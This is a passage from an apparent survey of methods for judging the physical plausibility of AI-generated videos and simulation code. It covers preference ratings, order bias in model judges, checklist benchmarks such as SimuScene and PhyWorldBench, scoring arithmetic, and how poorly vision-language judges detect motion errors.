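Suppose 100 viewers compare outputs A and B, and 75 prefer A. The odds are 75 to 25, or 3, so A's rating is ln 3 = 1.10 above B's. Another 100 viewers compare C and A, and 60 prefer C because its bounce is livelier. The odds are 1.5, so C's rating is 0.41 above A's. If A's rating is set to 0, C's is 0.41 and B's is −1.10. From these ratings, we would expect C to beat B with odds of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, or in 82% of votes. If viewers also compare C with B and the result is different, software finds the ratings that best fit all three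 sets of votes. In a real ranking, each model gets a rating based on votes from many tasks.

B is rightly last because its physics is wrong, but C is above A only as a matter of taste. The preference ratings don't show this difference. If all three outputs had been wrong, one of them would still have come first. A large gap doesn't necessarily mean a large error either, because an output with a tiny flaw can lose every vote if everyone notices it. Bansal and colleagues chose ratings over rankings partly because a preference doesn't measure how different two videos are.

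Ranking more than two outputs at once raises similar problems. In *PhysInOne* (2026), 34 people watched a reference video for each scene, then ranked generated videos in groups by physical plausibility, with no ties allowed. They ranked 801 videos in total, and the ranks were converted to scores. Under these rules, raters would have to put either A or C first even if they thought both were correct. They might also place B above C because they had just watched A as the reference.

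### Dependence on order

Model judges often favour whichever output comes first, though most of the evidence is from text. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two summaries changed the winner in 24% of pairs for the most consistent of four judges and 53% for the least. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges kept their verdict after a swap in 64.8% of comparisons. They chose whichever answer came first in both orders 15.0% of the time, and whichever came second 4.2% of the time.

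Random mistakes can't explain the highest rates at which judges changed their verdict when the two outputs were swapped. If a judge picks the output it prefers with probability *p* each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found different winners in 55.4% of swapped pairs, so the order must have influenced some judges. One of them, a Gemma model, picked the output shown first in about 88% of its choices.

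Video judges can have the same problem. In *MEDit-Bench*, Ogata, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini-3-pro to choose between professional and model-made edits of a video, and found its preferences unreliable because of severe order bias. Other judges were less biased. In *AesRM* (2026), a model trained to compare the aesthetics of videos reversed its choice in fewer than 20% of pairs. When *PlaylistEval* (2026) swapped the order of two answers about long videos, Qwen-3.8-Max chose the same position both times in 14.8% of cases and Gemini-3.7-Flash in 21.6%, while weaker judges did so more often. None of these tests was about physics, so they don't show how large the effect would be for A and B.

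A common remedy is to ask in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree, as Ogata and colleagues did. This doubles the number of queries and leaves many pairs undecided. *OSCAR* (2026) instead adds the effect of order to the Bradley–Terry model. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the ordinary model ranked claude-v1 first, but including order put GPT-4 first, in line with human votes.

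Overall scores avoid order bias because the judge scores each output independently, as *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) notes. Pairwise comparison, however, is less sensitive to how strict the judge is, since a harsh judge and a lenient one can still agree on which output is better.

### Preference for polish

A good-looking output can get a better physics score than it deserves, especially if one question covers both appearance and physics. *WBench* (2026) has a single score for "visual plausibility", which combines appearance with physical behaviour. Its judge also gets only two frames per second. For a ball dropped from 1 m, the first frame shows the release and the second shows the ball just after the bounce. In the second frame, the balls in A and B are both about 15 cm above the floor, so the frames don't show how either one fell.

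Length is the nearest equivalent to polish in text. Judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people chose it in 60.2%. The gap between judges and people grew to about nine points for overall quality when one answer was at least twice as long as the other.

People seem able to judge physics separately from appearance when the question separates them. Physics ratings in VideoPhy-2 had a correlation of only 0.09 with an automatic measure of aesthetic quality. In *Proprio* (2026), viewers preferred one method's videos for physical plausibility about two thirds of the time. When both videos started from the same picture, most viewers had no preference between them on appearance. *PhysLoop* (2026) has raters score plausibility and realism separately and tells them not to raise the physics score because a video looks good.

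These precautions don't help with errors that people can't see. *Phase-aware video generation for physics-grounded dynamics and interactions* (2026) acknowledges that its viewers' ratings measure perceived plausibility, not physical truth.

### Close and distant pairs

An inconsistent judge can still produce a good ranking, depending on which pairs it gets wrong. In September 2026, Brocai and Becker tested this in *Pair Difficulty Matters* with six small judge models and two sets of 200 texts that people had already rated, one of school reading passages and one of student essays.

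Judges reversed their verdicts mostly when the two texts had similar human ratings. On the reading passages, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap in 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Mistakes on close pairs have little effect on a ranking, because the two texts belong near each other and random errors average out over many comparisons. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict in only 22% of all pairs, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the human one. GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict in 78% of pairs, and its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.69.

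Across the 12 combinations of judge and text set, consistency on distant pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking. The correlation for consistency on all pairs was 0.56 and not statistically significant. Brocai and Becker also simulated judges that all agreed with human choices 60% of the time. The judges that made their mistakes on distant pairs produced much worse rankings than the others.

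*The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern for motion. Twenty-one volunteers picked the more physically plausible of two generated videos. They strongly preferred two methods with low motion error over one with high error, but only moderately preferred one of the low-error methods over the other.

This is reassuring if physical errors are as visible as they are serious. Output B's error is serious but hard to see, so a judge may treat A and B as a close pair even though they differ greatly in physical accuracy. If a model makes the same error in every simulation of a falling object, judges will keep missing it, and more votes won't average it out. Human ratings won't reveal the problem if the raters miss it too.

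### What these schemes do well

Overall scores and pairwise comparisons need almost no preparation. Raters can answer the same question about a falling ball, a flooded tunnel or a rover on sand, and nobody has to film a reference or work out in advance what could go wrong. These methods can also be cheap, as when Bansal and colleagues paid $2,600 for about 51,000 human judgements, or roughly five cents each.

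A judge asked a broad question can also notice faults that nobody listed. VideoPhy-2 gave raters three physical rules to check for each clip, but they could add other violations and had to consider the whole clip in their overall rating. The generated clips showed faults that few people would think to cover when writing rules for a jet-ski race or a sledgehammer blow, such as a jet ski that started moving backwards and a broken board that appeared out of nowhere.

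Comparing two outputs side by side can make an error easier to see. Someone who watches B alone may notice nothing, but next to A its ball is up to 25 cm lower during the fall. The viewer then only needs to know that falling objects speed up to tell that B is wrong. B and C differ in both the fall and the height of the bounce, so a vote for C doesn't show which difference the viewer was judging.

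## Checklists of yes-or-no questions

With a checklist, a judge assesses the fall and the bounce separately. Someone writes yes-or-no questions for one task, such as whether the ball speeds up as it falls, and the judge answers each question for every output. The judge doesn't need a reference, because the same answers can be right for many different videos. For example, outputs A and C both show a ball that bounces lower each time.

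### From a description to a verdict

SimuScene, which Wang and colleagues released in February 2026 and revised that summer, applies this method to generated code. It contains 7,659 scene descriptions covering 52 concepts. Mechanics accounts for 46% of them, electromagnetism for 26%, optics for 11%, fluid mechanics for 9% and thermodynamics for 7%. The test set consists of 334 descriptions that people have checked, and the rest are for training. A scene goes through six steps:

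1. **Writing the questions.** GPT-4o invents a basic scene for a concept, such as a disk spinning on a frictionless table, and adds one to three conditions, such as a collision. It discards scenes it considers implausible. For the others, it writes statements that should all be true of a faithful video. Each scene has between four and twelve, most often six to ten.
2. **Checking coverage.** A second model assumes that every statement is true and decides whether that would be enough to judge the whole motion. If it finds gaps or errors, it revises the list.
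3. **Generating code.** The tested model reads the description, but not the questions, and writes a Python program.
4. **Rendering.** The researchers run the program, which should produce a video of 10 to 20 seconds.
5. **Answering.** A VLM marks each statement true or false. If it can't tell from the video, it has to answer false.
6. **Combining.** The video passes only if every answer is true (all-or-nothing scoring).

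The coverage check compares the questions only with the description, so it can find a missing event but is likely to overlook a missing physical law. For example, if the description is "a ball is dropped from 1 m and bounces", questions about the drop and the bounce cover everything in it, even if none of them is about acceleration.

Two doctoral students in computer vision each spent about 30 hours checking whether the test scenes were clear and plausible and whether the questions for each scene covered its motion. This check seems necessary because only about 84% of 100 training examples met the same standard. The main faults were ambiguous descriptions and incomplete questions. But the students judged visible, qualitative motion and didn't check numbers, so they could easily miss a case like the ball that takes 1.6 seconds to fall 1.2 m.

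Such cases are more likely because one of GPT-4o's instructions requires every process to last more than ten seconds, while most falls and collisions end much sooner. In one published scene, a 1 kg aluminium sphere drops through a 2.5 m tall tube whose lower half contains sugar solution, and takes 16 seconds to reach the bottom. The fall through the air takes half a second, so the sphere would have to sink through the solution at about 8 cm per second. In a wide tube, that would require a liquid about five times as thick as honey, and sugar solutions are much thinner than honey.

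### A charged particle in a dome

SimuScene gives an example of such a checklist for electric potential. A particle with a mass of 1.5 g and a charge of 1.5 microcoulombs sits at the base of a clear dome 1.5 m across. An electric field of 600 N/C points outward from the centre, and fine sandpaper lines the inside of the dome. According to the description, the released particle spirals up the inner surface and gradually slows down. The judge has to confirm seven statements, reworded here as questions.

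| Question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| 1. Is there a hemispherical dome? | object |
| 2. Does the particle start at the dome's base? | starting position |
| 3. Does it move along the inner surface? | path |
| 4. Does it move in a spiral? | path |
| 5. Does it visibly slow down as it climbs? | change in speed |
| 6. Does it take a visible amount of time to reach the top? | duration |
| 7. Does it reach the top? | final position |

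Five of the seven questions are about motion, but only the fifth is about how the speed changes. None of them depends on the charge or the field, so all the answers would be the same for an uncharged marble flicked up the wall.

The field would not produce the described spiral. A radial field points straight outward from the centre, so at every point of the dome it pushes the particle directly into the wall, with no component along the wall to lift it or move it sideways. The force (charge times field) is also only 0.0009 N, about a sixteenth of the particle's weight of 0.0147 N. A particle released from rest would stay at the base.

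An initial push wouldn't fix the description. Neither gravity nor a radial field can change the particle's rotation about the dome's vertical axis, and friction slows that rotation but doesn't end it while the particle is still moving. A particle that circles the axis can therefore get close to the top but can't pass exactly through it, so questions 4 and 7 are strictly incompatible, though most viewers would accept a near miss. The particle would also need to move faster than 2.6 m/s near the top to stay on the wall, so it would fall off if it slowed to a gentle stop there.

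The mistake probably comes from how GPT-4o built the scene. It began with a charged particle spiralling in an electric field, then added a conductor's shape and surface friction. The final description specifies a radial field and gives numbers, but keeps the spiral. No step in the procedure calculates whether the stated forces would produce the stated motion.

A program that calculates the forces correctly would show a particle sitting still, so it would pass questions 1 and 2 and fail the other five. A program that draws a slowing spiral without calculating the forces can pass all seven. For this scene, the checklist therefore gives a higher score for following the description than for correct physics. In one of the failures that Wang and colleagues show, the judge rejected a video of the dome because the particle didn't reach the top.

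The revised version of SimuScene makes narrower claims about what it measures. The original title referred to code generation "to simulate physical scenarios", and the new one refers to "physics-inspired animations". Wang and colleagues now state that the benchmark doesn't directly evaluate numerical accuracy, calibrated parameters or exact trajectories. That description fits the dome scene. However, the instructions for the tested models still include a request for precise physical equations, and the project's web page, *SimuScene* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), still presents it as a benchmark of physical simulation. A model that takes the request for precise equations literally can score lower than one that draws whatever the text describes.

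### Scores of ten models

The table gives the scores of all ten models that Wang and colleagues tested.

| Model | Pass@8 | Avg@8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 52.7% | 21.5% |
| o3 | 45.2% | 15.9% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 41.0% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.7% | 14.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.4% | 12.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.0% | 10.5% |
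| Qwen3-32B | 30.5% | 11.1% |

Many attempts failed before the judge could answer any questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs ran without error 99% of the time but produced a playable video in only 38% of attempts. About a third of those videos passed. With o4-mini, 79% of attempts produced a playable video, and 22% of those passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore ranks below o4-mini overall, although its playable videos passed more often. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate on playable videos, at 37%, compared with a little over a quarter for DeepSeek-R1-0528.

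A file that won't play is a programming failure and reveals nothing about a model's understanding of physics. The pass rates among playable videos show that the main score combines skill in programming with skill in physics, and that problems with video files can move a model several places in the ranking. These pass rates aren't a clean measure of physics, because models may produce playable videos more often for easy scenes.

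DeepSeek-R1-0528's Avg@8 also varied by field: 28% in mechanics, 26% in thermodynamics, 21% in both electromagnetism and fluid mechanics, and 8% in optics. Wang and colleagues suggest that models see little optics in training. Another possible reason is that optical effects are harder to draw. A program can show a bouncing ball by moving a circle, but to show a prism it has to trace and colour many rays.

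### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

With all-or-nothing scoring, a single mistake by the judge can fail a fully correct video. If the judge marks 5% of true statements as false, and its mistakes are independent, such a video passes all *n* questions with probability 0.95ⁿ.

| Questions | Correct outputs that pass |
|---|---|
| 4 | 81% |
| 7 | 70% |
| 12 | 54% |

With seven questions for every scene, a model that simulated everything perfectly would get an Avg@8 of only about 70%. Scenes with more questions would also look harder, even if the model simulated every scene equally well.

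A judge that sometimes fails correct outputs lowers Avg@8 but hardly affects Pass@8, because a perfect model would almost certainly get at least one of its eight attempts past the judge. False passes affect Pass@8 much more. If a wrong output has a 3% chance of passing, a model that never got a scene right would have an Avg@8 of 3% but a Pass@8 of 22%, since the chance that at least one of eight wrong outputs passes is 1 − 0.97⁸.

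Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A judge that doesn't recognise a rectangle as a metal plate will probably get every question about the plate wrong, and may do so in all eight videos. When mistakes cluster like this, more than 70% of correct outputs pass seven questions, and fewer than 22% of scenes get a false pass in eight attempts. The direction of both effects stays the same. (The 87.8% agreement between SimuScene's judge and people is for whole videos, so it doesn't give the error rate for single questions.)

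A longer checklist doesn't necessarily catch more errors. Each extra question adds a risk of rejecting a good simulation, but helps catch a bad one only if the bad one fails that question. Five more questions about the ball's colour and the floor's position, for example, would make the test stricter but no better at detecting bad physics.

Another way to grade an output is by the fraction of questions it passes. With the same 5% error rate, a correct output would score 95% on average, regardless of the list's length. Wang and colleagues also define this fraction, but only as a possible training reward.

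Fraction scoring gives too much credit for easy questions. A still picture of a dome with a particle at its base passes two of the seven questions and would score 29%, although nothing moves. A spiral at constant speed passes six and would score 86%, although it fails the only question about a change in speed. Weighting the questions could reduce the problem. SimuScene's coverage check includes a request to rate each question's importance from 0 to 1, but all questions count equally in the final verdict.

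### Basic and key standards for generated video

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PhyWorldBench*, use shorter checklists and keep questions about objects separate from questions about physics. The benchmark has 350 scenes in ten categories, each with three versions of the prompt, which makes 1,050 prompts in total. Computer science students wrote two kinds of question for each scene:

- **Basic Standards** require the right objects and the right event.
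- **Key Standards** require the physical behaviour that would be visible if the event really happened.

For example, if a prompt describes dropping a feather and a stone, the Basic Standards could require both objects to appear and fall, and a Key Standard could require the stone to fall much faster. Three people answered the questions for each video, and the majority answer counted. A video succeeded only if it met every Basic and Key Standard. All twelve video generators failed on a prompt similar to the feather and stone example.

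Pika 2.0 had the highest success rate, 26.2%. Its videos met the Basic Standards 52.1% of the time and the Key Standards 31.4% of the time. So nearly half of its videos had the wrong objects or event, and about half of the rest got the physics right. A single pass rate wouldn't distinguish these two kinds of failure. All twelve generators date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't apply to current ones.

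Several of the stronger generators often replaced difficult motion with a still or nearly still scene. Gu and colleagues examined 50 failed videos from each generator and found this problem in 34% of Pika's and 24% of Sora's, but in only 4% of Open-Sora's and 4% of LTX-Video's. Those last two generators more often failed in basic ways, such as distorting objects. A checklist's wording determines whether it catches a still scene. For example, a still video fails "Does the glass fall and break?" but passes "Is the video free of objects that float or pass through each other?"

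Gu and colleagues also included prompts that deliberately break the laws of physics, such as one for a glass of wine under reversed gravity. No generator succeeded on more than about 4% of these. For the wine prompt, the generator produced a still picture of an ordinary glass. A checklist can test such prompts because its questions can require any outcome, even an impossible one. For the same reason, a checklist for the dome scene can contradict physics without anyone noticing.

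The benchmark also has an automatic judge, a multimodal model that receives eight evenly spaced frames and describes the objects, the event and any physical phenomena. It then answers the questions from this description alone, so it can't check details that the description leaves out. In a five-second clip, the frames are more than half a second apart, so a ball could fall 1 m between two of them.

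### Fractions and full passes in practice

*ChronoAgentic* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from SimuScene's, reports figures that can be used to compare fraction scoring with all-or-nothing scoring. In the ChronoAgentic system, language models plan a scene, write a program for the Chrono physics engine, and repair the program until it passes their own review. The researchers tested the system on 80 scenes from PhyWorldBench, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

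| Way of counting | Score |
|---|---|
| Key Standards met | 135 of 146 (92.5%) |
| Scenes that met all their Key Standards | 71 of 80 (88.8%) |
| Scenes that met every standard of both kinds | 66 of 80 (82.5%) |

The first two scores are close because the lists are short, with fewer than two Key Standards per scene on average. If each scene had seven standards, and each still had an independent 92.5% chance of being met, only 58% of scenes would meet them all. With twelve standards, only 39% would. A pass rate of 82.5% on PhyWorldBench therefore couldn't be compared with one of 21.5% on SimuScene even if the scenes, judges and tested systems were the same.

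The best video generator, Pika, met every standard on 52.5% of the same 80 scenes, twice its success rate in the original benchmark. The two rates are not directly comparable. The smaller set leaves out prompts for events that violate physics and prompts about people and animals, and a model judge answered the questions in place of people. The comparison with ChronoAgentic is also uneven, because its programs went through repeated repairs before judging, while each generator made one video per scene. The judge also belongs to the same model family as ChronoAgentic's visual reviewer.

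ChronoAgentic did worst on fluids and particles, where half of the scenes met their Key Standards. In three of the five failures, the program drew snow, paint or lava as separate spheres, and the judge didn't accept that the material accumulated, spread or thickened as it should. The motion may have been reasonable, but a checklist about a video can only test what the video shows.

### Questions in stages and explicit outcomes

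PhyGenBench, an earlier video benchmark by Meng, Liao and colleagues (2024), has 160 prompts, each covering one of 27 physical laws. It divides its questions into three stages. The judge first checks whether the key phenomenon appears, then whether the event unfolds in the right order, and finally whether the video as a whole looks natural. For a bouncing ball, the judge could check in the second stage that the ball is in the air, then on the floor, then in the air again.

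Checking the order catches errors that single frames can't reveal, such as a puddle that freezes into an ice cube in a warm room. But it only works when events have a fixed order. Gu and colleagues decided against using this grader for PhyWorldBench because many of their scenes don't have one. The ten balls in the spinning hexagon don't either, since any of them may hit a wall first. And output B easily passes this check, because its ball falls, lands and rises in the right order.

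*PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, prompts that allow several endings. If the prompt is only "a ball rolls across a table", a video of the ball stopping halfway is reasonable, but a question about its fall would penalise it. *PhyGround* therefore adds to the prompt that the ball reaches the edge, falls off and bounces on the floor. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted these additions for prompts that didn't already give an outcome, and the researchers checked them by hand.

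They also removed prompts without a single clear outcome. They cut one about spaghetti breaking into pieces because no particular number of pieces is correct, and one about a javelin throw because the prompt doesn't determine whether the javelin should fly 30 m or 60 m. The remaining 250 prompts have outcomes a viewer can check without going through the video frame by frame.

Stating the outcome makes grading fairer and prevents a generator from avoiding the event. But the generator then only has to show what happens instead of predicting it, and PhyWorldBench suggests that this is easier. All seven open generators in its comparison followed physics more often when the prompts included the physical consequences. CogVideoX-1.5 improved the most, from 12.3% to 17.7%.

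PhyGround uses yes-or-no questions to guide the judge, who grades each video from 1 to 5 on two to four of 13 physical laws. The scale lets the judge grade a slightly wrong path differently from an object flying upward. Before grading a law, the judge considers two or three fixed questions about it. Lin, Akbari and colleagues worded most of them to detect violations, such as one solid object passing through another.

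Fixed questions save the work of writing a new list for each prompt, but they don't suit every scene. One question is whether liquid that hits a surface produces visible droplets, spray or ripples, and an answer of "no" counts as a violation. That works for water thrown at a wall, but honey poured gently onto a plate produces no droplets or spray, so a correct video could lose marks.

For gravity, the judge checks whether any unsupported object hovers, whether a heavy object drifts down too slowly, and whether anything falls sideways. The second question would probably catch many of the generated videos in which Thozhiyoor and colleagues measured gravity far below Earth's, but it wouldn't catch output B, whose ball reaches the floor at almost exactly the right time.

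### Interactive programs

ArtifactsBench, which a team at Tencent released in 2025, extends checklists to interactive code, such as web pages, small games and visualisations. Software runs the generated program and takes screenshots at several moments. A multimodal model uses the screenshots and the code to grade the program against a checklist written for that task. As in PhyGround, the checklist guides a score on a scale instead of a strict pass or fail.

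Interactive programs need questions about what happens after an action. For a web version of the bouncing ball, one question could be whether pressing a button drops the ball again from the same height. A grader can answer that from screenshots taken before and after the click, but those screenshots are much less useful for judging the fall itself.

### A checklist that output B passes

The results for the three bouncing balls depend heavily on the choice of questions. The first six questions in the table are a reasonable checklist for the prompt "a ball is dropped from 1 m and bounces". They cover everything in it, and all three outputs pass.

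| Question | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ball start above the floor? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it move downward after its release? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it touch the floor before it moves upward? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it stay above the floor throughout? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does each bounce rise less high than the one before? | yes | yes | yes |
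| Does the ball eventually come to rest? | yes | yes | yes |
| **Does it cover clearly more distance in the last third of its falling time than in the first third?** | yes | **no** | yes |
| **Does it leave the floor no faster than it arrived?** | yes | **no** | yes |
| Does it rise to about 64 cm after the first bounce? | yes | yes | **no** |

B fails the seventh question because its ball doesn't speed up. In A and C, the ball covers about 11 cm in the first third of the fall, 33 cm in the second and 56 cm in the last. In B, it covers 33 cm in each. A judge can see this without estimating the acceleration, because the last distance should be five times the first, not equal to it.

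The eighth question detects the energy that B's ball gains in the bounce. The ninth is a bad question because it uses A as the reference, so it rejects the correct output C and accepts B.

A question writer who followed SimuScene's rules would probably leave out the two useful questions. SimuScene tells GPT-4o to write enough questions to determine whether the motion follows the laws of physics, and mentions checking that a ball in free fall moves downward. But it also tells GPT-4o to avoid specific numbers and questions about speed, acceleration and distance. GPT-4o didn't always follow these rules, as the question about the slowing particle in the dome shows, but where it did, a video like B could pass.

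Some questions about speed, such as how many seconds the fall takes, are best avoided because a correct simulation can fail them. SimuScene's prompt requires a video of at least ten seconds that ends when the process does, but the motion in output A stops after about four. To follow both instructions, a program has to slow the motion to about 40% of its real speed, which makes gravity look about a sixth as strong. The comparison between the first and last thirds still works at any constant playback speed.

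The judge needs enough frames to answer the question, though. At 30 frames per second, the fall lasts about 13 frames at normal speed, which is enough, but a judge that receives only two frames per second can't compare the thirds. If a program left a mark at the ball's position every 0.05 seconds, a single frame at the end of the fall would show the spacing well enough to tell B from the other two.

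The question about the last third also doesn't suit every falling object. A steel ball sinking through honey quickly reaches a constant speed, so a correct simulation would fail it. The checklist's writer therefore has to work out the motion first, the step GPT-4o missed for the particle in the dome.

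## How well a vision-language model judges motion

A question about a falling ball is useful only if the judge can tell what the ball does. In most of these benchmarks the judge is a vision-language model, and such models do badly on several tests of physical prediction. The judge may therefore lack the understanding of motion that it is used to test in other models. There is some evidence that judging a motion is easier than predicting one, provided the judge can make out what moved and where it went, which would make this less of a problem.

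### What the judge receives

PhyWorldBench's automatic judge, GPT-4o, receives only eight frames per clip. If a ball falls 1 m at a random moment in a five-second clip, there is about a 28% chance that no frame shows it falling. Otherwise, exactly one frame does. In either case, even a perfect judge couldn't use the fall to tell output B from output A.

For ChronoAgentic, Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full video at 24 frames per second, which puts about 11 frames in the same fall, to expose errors that develop over time. But they also changed the judge and the set of scenes, and they didn't run both procedures on the same videos, so their results don't show what effect the extra frames had. They warn against comparing their scores with the official ones.

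Studies that varied only the number of frames shown to the model found little effect. *PhyGround* (Lin and colleagues) tested three judges at one, two, four and eight frames per second, and the scores hardly changed. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also reports that sampling more frames barely helped models detect physical errors.

One possible reason is that models don't use all the frames they get. *PhysicalRealismBench-U*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, tested this by printing a random number on each of 120 frames and having models read the numbers back. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 72% of them from the video, and Qwen3.5-plus recovered none. Both models read every number when given the same frames as separate images. Gemini also recovered every number from the video when the numbers were consecutive, apparently by counting to fill the gaps. Sending frames as separate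 images easily fixes this problem, though reading a number is much simpler than measuring motion.

*PhyMetric* (2026) gives each yes-or-no question its own frames, so a question about a fall can come with several frames from the fall and none from the rest of the clip. But each question has set frame positions on a fixed scale of 120 time points, so the judge may see the wrong moments if a generated ball drops earlier or later than expected.

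The judge's verdicts aren't stable with full video either. In ChronoAgentic's results, the judge was least consistent about a tossed handful of rice, a wet cloth dragged across a counter and a tumbleweed crossing uneven ground. All three scenes failed. If they had passed, the system's score would have been 86.3% instead of 82.5%.

In another scene, a dry twig had to snap without bending first. The program built the twig from four straight, rigid pieces, so it couldn't bend, and no frame shows any bending. The judge still failed it for bending. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also reviewed the video during construction, with a different prompt, and described the twig as straight.

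### Agreement with people on SimuScene

SimuScene contains the most detailed check of a checklist judge. Wang and colleagues took eight programs by DeepSeek-R1-0528 for each of the 334 test scenes. Of these 2,672 programs, 2,136 produced a usable video. Two people watched every video and decided whether it faithfully showed the described motion. They agreed on 87% of the videos and settled the rest by discussion. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, applied the usual all-or-nothing checklist.

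| | People passed it | People failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it | 613 | 108 | 721 |
| Judge failed it | 152 | 1,263 | 1,415 |
| Total | 765 | 1,371 | 2,136 |

The judge and the people agreed on 1,876 videos, or 87.8%. A judge that failed every video without watching would have agreed on 64.2%. People passed 35.8% of the videos and the judge passed 33.8%, so the agreement expected by chance is

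*p*ₑ = 0.358 × 0.338 + 0.642 × 0.662 = 0.546,

and Cohen's kappa is (0.878 − 0.546) / (1 − 0.546), or about 0.73. That is good agreement, well above what the high failure rate alone would produce.

These counts don't match the benchmark's main results. 721 passes would give DeepSeek-R1-0528 an Avg@8 of 27.0%, but its published score is 21.5%, which implies that only about 27% of the usable videos passed. If the judge and the people had each passed 27% of them, kappa would be about 0.69, so the mismatch hardly affects the conclusion.

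The judge's 87.8% looks as good as the 87% agreement between the two people, but the comparison flatters the judge. Whenever the two people disagreed, the final label matched one of them. On average, then, each person agreed with the final labels on 93.5% of the videos. The judge was wrong on 12.2%, nearly twice as often as a single person. (The comparison favours the people somewhat, because they also decided the final labels.)

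The judge failed 20% of the videos that people had passed, and passed 8% of those they had failed. These errors nearly cancel for the model graded here, so the judge's average is close to the human one, but they might not cancel for other models. At the same error rates, a model whose usable videos were all correct would score 80% on them, and a model with no correct videos would score 8%. The judge would rank the two correctly but understate the gap between them.

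Pass@8 is more vulnerable to false passes. At this rate, if errors were independent, there would be a 48% chance that at least one of eight wrong videos of a scene passes. The true figure is probably lower because errors cluster, but some scenes counted as solved in at least one of eight attempts are likely to be false passes.

Three other vision-language models agreed with the human labels slightly less often. GLM-4.6V agreed 84.5% of the time, Qwen3-VL-235B 84.3% and InternVL-3.5 83.4%. If they passed about as many videos as Qwen2.5-VL did, their kappas are between 0.63 and 0.66.

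Access to the video matters far more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-VL answer the questions from the program's code alone, with two added questions about whether the code would run and save a video. Agreement with people fell to 69.1%, barely better than if the model had failed every video, and kappa fell to about 0.25. The code-only judge rejected 65% of the videos that people had passed.

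An analysis of 252 disagreements shows what the video judge got wrong:

- In 36%, it failed to match the shapes on the screen to the objects in the description. In one video, for example, it found no plate under a suspended ball, although people did.
- In 35%, it misjudged the motion, as when it found no sign of melting in a ball of ice that people saw melt.
- In 19%, it overlooked that part of the motion happened outside the picture.
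- The remaining 10% were errors about contact, suspension or the direction of motion.

So more than half of these errors have little to do with physics. The programs draw objects as plain circles and rectangles, and labeling the shapes might prevent many errors of the first kind.

The human labels also limit what this study can show. The two people decided whether a video matched its description, so agreement with them shows that the judge can usually tell whether a described event happened. They didn't measure speeds or check forces, and they could well have passed output B, so a judge can agree closely with them and still be unable to detect a wrong acceleration.

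### Violations that nobody described

Judges do much worse when they have to find an error without knowing what to look for. *TRAVL* (Motamed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ImplausiBench, a set of 150 real and 150 generated videos. Each generated video starts from the first frame of a real one but contains a clear violation of physics, such as an object floating, vanishing, splitting or passing through something solid. The models had to say whether the events followed physics and why. People checked every answer, so a model got no credit for calling a video implausible for the wrong reason.

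| Model | Correct on videos with a violation | Correct on real videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18.7% | 96.7% |
| InternVideo2.5 | 12.7% | 92.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 3.3% | 98.7% |

All five models lean heavily towards answering "plausible". A model that always gave this answer would score close to 100% on real videos and zero on the others, and LLaVA-NeXT comes close to this. Such a model would appear very accurate on a benchmark of mostly correct videos.

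Physion-Eval uses Youden's J, which a judge can't inflate by marking most clips realistic. Zhang and colleagues mixed real clips with an equal number of generated clips that had clear physical errors, then asked 16 untrained viewers and ten models to mark each clip as realistic or not. J is the share of real clips marked realistic minus the share of flawed clips marked realistic. A judge that marks 90% of real clips and 60% of flawed ones realistic has a J of 30 points, and one that marks every clip realistic has a J of zero.

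| | Filmed from outside the action | Filmed from the actor's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained viewers, range across five video generators | 25 to 37 | 48 to 62 |
| Best result by any model | 19 | 10 |

Gemini 3 Pro missed 74% of the flawed clips of the first kind and 90% of the second. Letting models reason for longer hardly helped. Even when a model reported an error, its explanation could be wrong. In one clip, a piece of ice sprays water for no reason and grows as it melts. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead reported a problem with a shadow that wasn't there, and gave the wrong time for it.

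People weren't very good at this either, at least on third-person clips. Their J of 25 to 37 means that they accepted many flawed clips, rejected many real ones, or both. The best model scored not far below that range, but it was far behind people on first-person clips.

The violations in these two studies are mostly visible events. Output B's error, a wrong rate of motion, is closer to the violations in *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026). The scenes in *Principia* contain two objects that obey the same law, so their motions must have a fixed relation whatever the scale or frame rate. For example, two blocks of different mass sliding down equally steep and equally rough ramps must reach the bottom at the same time.

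To test vision-language models, Thozhiyoor and colleagues made correct and incorrect versions of such scenes in a simulator. The right answer for each video is therefore known, and the videos lack the visual glitches of generated video, which could give the violation away. They tested four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best was right 67% of the time, and most were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models mostly failed even though the two-object design should make the task easier, since it lets them compare arrival times instead of judging acceleration.

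Newer studies report the same weakness. *PhysMRV* (2026) says multimodal models still perform far below people on ImplausiBench, GRASP and IntPhys 2. *PhysVista* (October 2026) reports substantial limitations in how models assess physical plausibility in both real and generated video. The newest models may do better, but benchmark developers who use one as a judge would need to show this first.

### Poor perception or poor physics

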